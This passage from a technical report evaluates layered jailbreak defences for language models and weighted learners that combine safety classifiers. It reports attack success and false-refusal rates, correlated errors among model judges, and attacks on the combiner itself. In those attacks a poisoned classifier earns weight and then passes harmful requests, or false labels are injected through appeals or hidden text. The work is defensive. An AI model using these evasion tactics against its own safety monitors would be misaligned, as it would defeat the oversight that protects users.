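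The assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused when used alone. The priming prompt and the aggregator each alter how the protected model answers, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, the stack refused 398 (99.5%), while the unprotected model refused 16%.

Most of the stack's protection came from the guard model. Adding the other six safeguards lowered attack success from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. In the running example of 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless requests, those rates mean 0.7 fewer misses and about 5,600 more false refusals. The larger stack would be worthwhile only if one miss were at least as bad as about 8,000 false refusals. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline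 requests than these test sets, so there would be fewer extra refusals in practice, but the larger stack would probably still not be worthwhile.

Long, Wang and colleagues, in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, distinguish between defences that make a model refuse all kinds of requests more often and defences that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The priming prompt looks like the first kind, since it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 8% to 39% and left the adaptive attack's success rate at 75%.

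Testing on ordinary requests alone can hide this problem. When Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block about 1% of general instructions, it blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar result for two other defences. On average, they refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones were 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the undefended model's.

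### A second attack changes the ranking

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the Vicuna tests with a second automated attack that works differently. It tried about 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the first attack.

| Safeguard | Success of first attack | Success of second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
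| Each of the other four | 72–75% | 21–24% |

The second attack had fewer tries, which can explain why it did worse against most safeguards but not why it did better against the guard model. The guard model classified more of the second attack's prompts as ordinary requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the second attack's attempts still failed against the guard model. But 78% also failed against the unprotected model, so the guard model seems to have contributed little. The comparison may somewhat understate its effect, because searches against a safeguard continued from prompts found in the unprotected run, so they had extra time.

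These results come from tests on two small, old models, using single-message attacks and 100 goals. The researchers used a fixed veto rule and no learned weights, so we can only infer from their figures what a weighted learner would have done.

Suppose Hedge chose one safeguard for each request, received correct labels and counted only misses. After 100 harmful requests from the first attack, the guard model would have about 3 misses, the aggregator 65 and the priming prompt 75. Hedge would then put nearly all its weight on the guard model. If attackers switched to the second attack, the guard model would miss about 19 requests in every 100 and the priming prompt about 7. The priming prompt would start 72 misses behind and close the gap by about 12 every 100 requests, so it would need about 600 more harmful requests to catch up.

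Over those 600 requests, the learner would miss about 116, compared with 44 for the priming prompt. Each safeguard would then have 119 misses in total, so the learner's regret would be close to zero. Counting false refusals would further delay the learner's shift toward the priming prompt, which refuses more harmless requests than the guard model does. Using Fixed Share or setting a minimum weight for each safeguard would shorten the delay.

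### Shared errors among language models

Guard models and prompted models are both language models, and research suggests that different language models make many of the same mistakes. Most of this research covers tasks other than misuse detection, so the exact figures may not apply here.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency:

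$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose two classifiers each err on 10% of requests and both err on 6%. Then both are right on 86%, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.92, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82 and $k$ is 0.56. When the two error rates are equal, as here, $k$ equals $\rho$.

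The paper's own version of the measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. The paper applies it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions seemed to explain little of this trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same tendency in a larger collection of models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The study also used some models to judge the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This supports the earlier concern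 about using judges related to a guard model.

More recent models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On a general benchmark, the models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote of the three was right on 68% of the pairs, less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

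Mixing strong and weak models made errors more varied. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one was about 0.07 on the general benchmark. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But varied errors help only if the added models are accurate enough for the voting rule. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

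Weighting the votes may recover little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority was right on 72% of questions, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. Weighting the judges by accuracy, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of this gap on any dataset.

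That result concerns fixed weights, but it also suggests a limit on Hedge. On two of Kohli's other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Hedge could close those gaps, as with the Colombian legal questions, but matching the accuracy predicted for independent judges would require information that the nine verdicts mostly don't contain. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found that three-model votes on radiology questions did no better than the best of the three models, in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. All three models chose the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions.

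### Combining rules with models

Adding a different kind of classifier can help more than adding another language model. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested classifiers that check the actions of AI agents, such as commands that could delete a database. One was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and four were language models. The test included 560 actions that the system should block.

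| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A classifier's accuracy on its own didn't predict how useful it was in combination with others. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but the added rules caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, yet it caught a few that such groups had let through.

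Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in this test. Even without an attacker, the rule set missed 53% of a separate collection of actions that it wasn't written for, and someone who knew the rules could avoid them all. The rules and models were nearly independent, which is a reason to try combining them, but this doesn't show how the combination would perform under attack.

### A test procedure

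A developer can combine the lessons from these studies in the following order:

1. **Fix the system and the scoring.** Record the decision rule, thresholds and model versions, and decide beforehand whether referring a request to a human counts as catching it. That choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. One of the language models in the same study was also a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches, so the test should log the version behind each verdict.
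2. **Check the judge.** Have people label a sample of answers without seeing the automatic verdicts, and count the cases where the judge refuses to decide separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards if they had counted those cases as failed attacks.
3. **Attack the unprotected model at least three times.** Record which goals succeed in each run. This gives the control correlation and the difficulty of each goal. If almost every attack fails, the developer needs a stronger attack or a weaker test model before measuring correlations. If intervals are too wide, halving them takes about four times as many goals.
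4. **Run the same prompts through every safeguard and the unprotected model.** For each safeguard, count the prompts it blocks that would otherwise have succeeded. For each pair, count the successful prompts that both miss.
5. **Attack the complete system.** Use at least two different kinds of attack that can adapt to it, and report the results separately. Compare them with the strongest safeguard attacked alone in the same way, with the same number of tries.
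6. **Measure false refusals on the complete system.** Use both ordinary requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. Include refusals by the protected model itself, since users experience them in the same way.
7. **Remove one safeguard at a time and repeat steps 5 and 6.** Keep a safeguard only if the misses it prevents are worth more than the false refusals it adds, at the prices the developer has chosen. A safeguard that does nothing against current attacks may still deserve a place if it stops another kind, as the likelihood filter did. It blocked none of the first attack's prompts but all of those that carried one known jailbreak string.
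8. **Replay the attacks in sequence if the weights are learned.** Let the weights settle on one kind of attack, then switch to another and count the misses before they recover. Use realistic delays for the labels, and compare the result with equal weights and with a veto rule.
9. **Choose the combination on one set of labelled requests and test it on another.** Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples to choose among voting rules for new tasks, and the procedure chose a plain majority in all eight. A more elaborate rule should have to beat the simple one on requests that played no part in choosing it.

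The developer should repeat the tests after changing the protected model, a classifier or a threshold, and when a new kind of attack appears.

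## Compromised classifiers and false labels

So far, this report has assumed that attackers control only the requests they send. An attacker may also control one of the classifiers, for example by poisoning its training data or tampering with an update. Attackers may also corrupt the labels used to set the weights.

Hedge's guarantee still holds with a compromised classifier, because the proof doesn't depend on how an expert produces its verdicts. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) points out that the experts can even adapt to the adversary. If the best honest classifier in the running example makes 200 mistakes, Hedge with $\beta = 0.874$ makes at most 231 expected mistakes, even if the attacker controls the other seven.

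The guarantee limits the system's total cost but not which requests it gets wrong. An attacker can let a compromised classifier gain weight through correct verdicts, then use that weight on the requests where an error does the most harm. Suppose the prices are again 50 for a miss and 1 for a false refusal, with $\beta = 0.6$. Over 10,000 requests, the compromised classifier makes no errors, while classifier A, the best honest one, accumulates its cost of 690. If the other six are well behind A, the compromised classifier then holds about 99.9% of the weight. The attacker then sends 13 harmful requests that A would catch, and the compromised classifier passes them all. The system answers about 12 of them, even if it receives a correct label after each one. The compromised classifier's cost is now 650, still below A's, so it remains the best expert and the regret bound holds. If the 12 answers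 concern nerve agents, a price of 50 each badly understates the harm.

### One honest expert and one malicious expert

Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, analyse the smallest case. An honest expert is right with probability $\mu$ on each request, independently of everything before. An attacker sets the other expert's verdicts, knowing $\mu$, the correct label and all past rounds, but not the honest expert's current verdict. If the malicious expert holds a share $p$ of the weight and the system follows one expert drawn by weight, the chance of an error is:

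| Malicious expert's verdict | Honest expert right | Honest expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False | $p$ | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | $1-p$ |

The shares change only when the experts disagree, and the one that was right gains.

Suppose first that the attacker must decide in advance which verdicts will be false. Etesami and colleagues prove that making every verdict false is then close to optimal over a long sequence. They conclude that multiplicative weights is not very robust, because a naive attacker does almost as much damage as a sophisticated one, but both do very little. With equal starting weights and $\beta = 1/2$, the malicious expert's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, which adds up to about 1.26 extra errors, however many requests arrive.

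An attacker who adapts to the weights can do more damage than one who follows a fixed plan. Etesami and colleagues compute the best adaptive policy by working backwards from the last request. The computation is manageable because the malicious expert's share of the weight depends only on how many more disagreements one expert has lost than the other. In their simulations, the adaptive policy's advantage over fixed plans grew with the number of requests. They also show that an attacker who knows nothing about the correct labels can do no better than toss a coin for each verdict. This limit offers little protection here, since people who write harmful requests know that the requests are harmful.

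*Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) describes a simple adaptive policy in which the malicious expert gives a false verdict, loses some weight, and then gives correct verdicts until an error by the honest expert restores the malicious expert's share of the weight. The table follows one typical cycle with $\beta = 1/2$ and an honest expert that is right 98% of the time.

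| Request | Malicious expert | Honest expert | Chance that the system errs | Malicious expert's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 to 50 | right | right | 0 | 1/3 |
| 51 | right | wrong | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The honest expert alone would have made one error in this cycle, while the system makes 7/6 in expectation. Over 10,000 requests, the honest expert would make 200 errors, and the attacker adds about 33 more. These extra errors grow in proportion to traffic, so Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights with a constant rate cannot resist a malicious expert.

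They also prove that no policy can raise the long-run error rate above $1-\mu^2$, which would be 396 errors here. The real limit is much lower, because the malicious expert can regain the weight it loses with a false verdict only when the honest expert errs, and each such exchange gains the attacker at most 1/6 of an error. With 200 honest errors, the attacker can therefore add at most about 35 errors, including the 1.26 from a final run of false verdicts. With $\beta = 0.874$, each exchange gains at most 0.034 of an error, and the attacker can add at most about 12 errors in total. A constant rate is therefore a minor weakness when every error counts equally.

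### A learning rate that falls over time

Bayraktar and colleagues also consider a learning rate that falls over time, $\eta_t = \sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$. They conclude that the system's long-run error rate then equals the honest expert's, which is the best possible result against this attacker. Their proof relies on a theorem about weights that the system recomputes in every round from each expert's total loss $L_i$:

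$$w_i = e^{-\eta_t L_i}.$$

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) gives a regret bound of about $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ for these weights. But Bayraktar and colleagues print an update that multiplies the current weight by $e^{-\eta_t \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the latest loss. The two rules are the same only if the rate $\eta_t$ is constant, and the printed rule does not have the guarantee.

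Under the printed rule, an early error reduces a classifier's weight more than a late one does. The malicious expert can therefore gain weight relative to the honest expert while errors count heavily, then give false verdicts later, when errors count for little. If its verdicts are correct on the first 9,604 of 10,000 requests and false on the rest, the printed rule makes about 360 expected errors, compared with about 215 for weights recomputed from total loss and 200 for the honest expert. A developer who wants a falling learning rate should therefore store each classifier's total loss and compute the weights from it.

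### Many corrupted experts

*Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta, 2017) simulates an attacker who controls a tenth of the experts. In each round, the attacker picks a hidden direction, +1 or −1, and the honest experts guess at random. The algorithm stops once its weighted vote matches the hidden direction. The attacker sees the honest guesses first and has just enough corrupted experts vote wrongly to make the weighted vote wrong, while the other corrupted experts vote correctly and gain weight.

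Averaged over 20 runs, the number of rounds before the first correct vote grew roughly in proportion to the number of experts. Aggarwal and colleagues prove no bound on mistakes or regret. They tested only small pools against a stronger attacker, who picks experts to corrupt along the way and can also flip some honest votes. Their honest experts are no better than chance, so the results are weak evidence about classifiers that are right 98% of the time. The tactic could still work with such classifiers, since several compromised ones could take turns being wrong and all keep good records.

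### False labels

An attacker can also lower a good classifier's weight by corrupting the labels. A user might appeal a refusal and persuade a reviewer that a harmful request was innocent. Text hidden in a request might cause a model judge to label the request harmless. Unlike honest labelling errors, these false labels can all count against the same classifier.

Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, measure the corruption by a total $C$. For each round, they take the largest change that the attacker makes to any expert's recorded loss, and they add these changes up. With equal prices, each false label adds 1 to $C$. It can change the system's recorded loss by at most 1 and the best expert's by at most 1, so

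$$\text{true regret} \le \text{recorded regret} + 2C.$$

This holds for any sequence of requests. In the running example, 50 false labels raise Hedge's guarantee from 231 expected mistakes to about 334.

Their main theorem adds an assumption that the true losses come from a fixed distribution, in which the best expert's average loss is lower than every other expert's by at least $\Delta$. Hedge with recomputed weights and $\eta_t = \sqrt{\ln N/t}$ then has regret of order

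$$\frac{\ln N}{\Delta} + C,$$

however many requests arrive, and the developer doesn't need to know $\Delta$ or $C$. No algorithm can avoid the linear growth in $C$. Suppose one of two experts is always right and the other always wrong, and the attacker makes both look perfect for the first $C$ rounds. The learner can only guess which is better, so it makes $C/2$ mistakes on average.

The theorem is less useful for a pool of similar classifiers. Its proof gives a bound of $1{,}744\ln N/\Delta + 32C$. A developer who knows $\Delta$ can use a fixed rate of $\Delta/2$ and get $4\ln N/\Delta + 4C$. With eight classifiers and $\Delta = 0.01$, the first term of this smaller bound is still about 832, while the rounds-only bound for 10,000 requests is 102. Attackers who change their methods also violate the theorem's assumption of a fixed distribution.

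Recomputing the weights also matters when labels are false. Suppose two classifiers err on 2% and 3% of requests, and false labels at the start add 50 errors to the better one's count. With recomputed weights, the better classifier makes up the difference after about 5,000 requests, and the system makes about 50 extra errors in the meantime. If the system instead multiplies the current weights by factors that depend on a falling rate, the early false labels keep their large effect, while later correct labels count for less and less. Recovery then takes about 400,000 requests and adds about 4,000 errors. Amir and colleagues prove that regret under this rule can be of order $C/\Delta$. In their simulations, the rule did better than recomputed weights when the labels were correct, but much worse when some were false.

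Ito points out that corrupted verdicts need a different measure of regret from corrupted labels. If the attacker changes a classifier's verdicts, the resulting errors are real, so regret should count them. Under the same assumption about $\Delta$, regret then grows only with $\sqrt{C}$, although the best expert may have become worse.

Error penalties and audits can magnify the effect of false labels. If the penalty is 50 for missed misuse and 1 for a false alarm, a judge who wrongly labels 14 harmless requests that classifier A passed as misuse more than doubles A's loss over all 10,000 requests. If the system audits only 5% of requests and scales up the results to cover the rest, each false audit label counts 20 times.

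Limiting the effect of each label doesn't stop someone who can submit many. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of reputation scores for AI agents, finds the same problem with ratings. Even if the size of each rating is limited, an attacker can raise an average by submitting many maximum ratings, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of existing ratings. Appeals therefore also need a limit per person. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) suggests asking new users for a deposit large enough to cover any damage they might do. A deposit for appeals would make manipulation more expensive, but it would also discourage some users with genuine complaints.

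### Audits, caps and alarms

Trusted audits are the best protection against false labels. In these audits, staff whom users cannot contact label a random sample of requests, and only those labels change the weights. False labels elsewhere then have no effect, and the regret theorems for random audits apply. However, 500 audits guarantee at most about 358 expected mistakes, compared with at most 231 when all 10,000 requests are labelled correctly. Each false label raises the limit for full labelling by about two mistakes, so audits give a better guarantee only if attackers can falsify more than about 60 labels.

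A developer can instead keep using all the labels and compare them with the audits. This check relies on sampling statistics, not on a regret theorem. If 100 of the 10,000 labels are false, 500 random audits have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only ten are false, the chance is about 40%. Audits are also weak against a compromised classifier that rarely errs. In the example at the start of this section, auditing 5% of requests would have about an even chance of missing all 13 harmful requests.

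Capping each classifier's share of the weight limits the damage from a compromised classifier. If the cap is $c$ and all the other classifiers flag a request, a system that draws one classifier by weight answers with probability at most $c$. In a deterministic weighted vote with $c$ below one half, the others always outvote the compromised classifier. However, the cap reduces accuracy when the leading classifier is not compromised. If the leading classifier errs on 2% of requests and the others on 5%, a cap of 50% adds about 150 mistakes in 10,000 requests. The extra mistakes grow in proportion to traffic, so Hedge's usual regret bound no longer holds.

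Using pairs of classifiers as experts caps each classifier at half of the total weight and still gives a regret bound. The cap holds because each pair follows one of its two members, chosen by coin toss. Eight classifiers form 28 pairs, and Hedge's theorem bounds the system's mistakes relative to the best pair's average. If the two best classifiers make 200 and 220 mistakes, their average is 210 and the bound is about 251. Classifiers from the same supplier should share one cap, since an attacker may compromise them together.

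A cap on a random draw gives little protection against repeated attempts, so a veto rule is safer where a single harmful answer could be catastrophic. Under a veto rule, a compromised classifier can cause false refusals, but it cannot let through anything that another classifier flags.

No theorem supports alarms on sudden weight changes, and they work better against false labels than against compromised classifiers. With $\beta = 0.874$, 50 false labels against the leading classifier multiply its weight by about 0.001, which is easy to notice. But the compromised classifier in the opening example still holds about 87% of the weight after ten false verdicts. A better alarm for that case would hold an answer for review whenever the leading classifier passes a request that most of the others flag. This would take up reviewers' time and delay some harmless users.

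Weight alarms also go off when the weights shift correctly in response to a new jailbreak. An alarm should therefore alert a person rather than freeze the weights automatically, because an attacker could trigger a freeze and then use a jailbreak that the combined classifier misses with the frozen weights.
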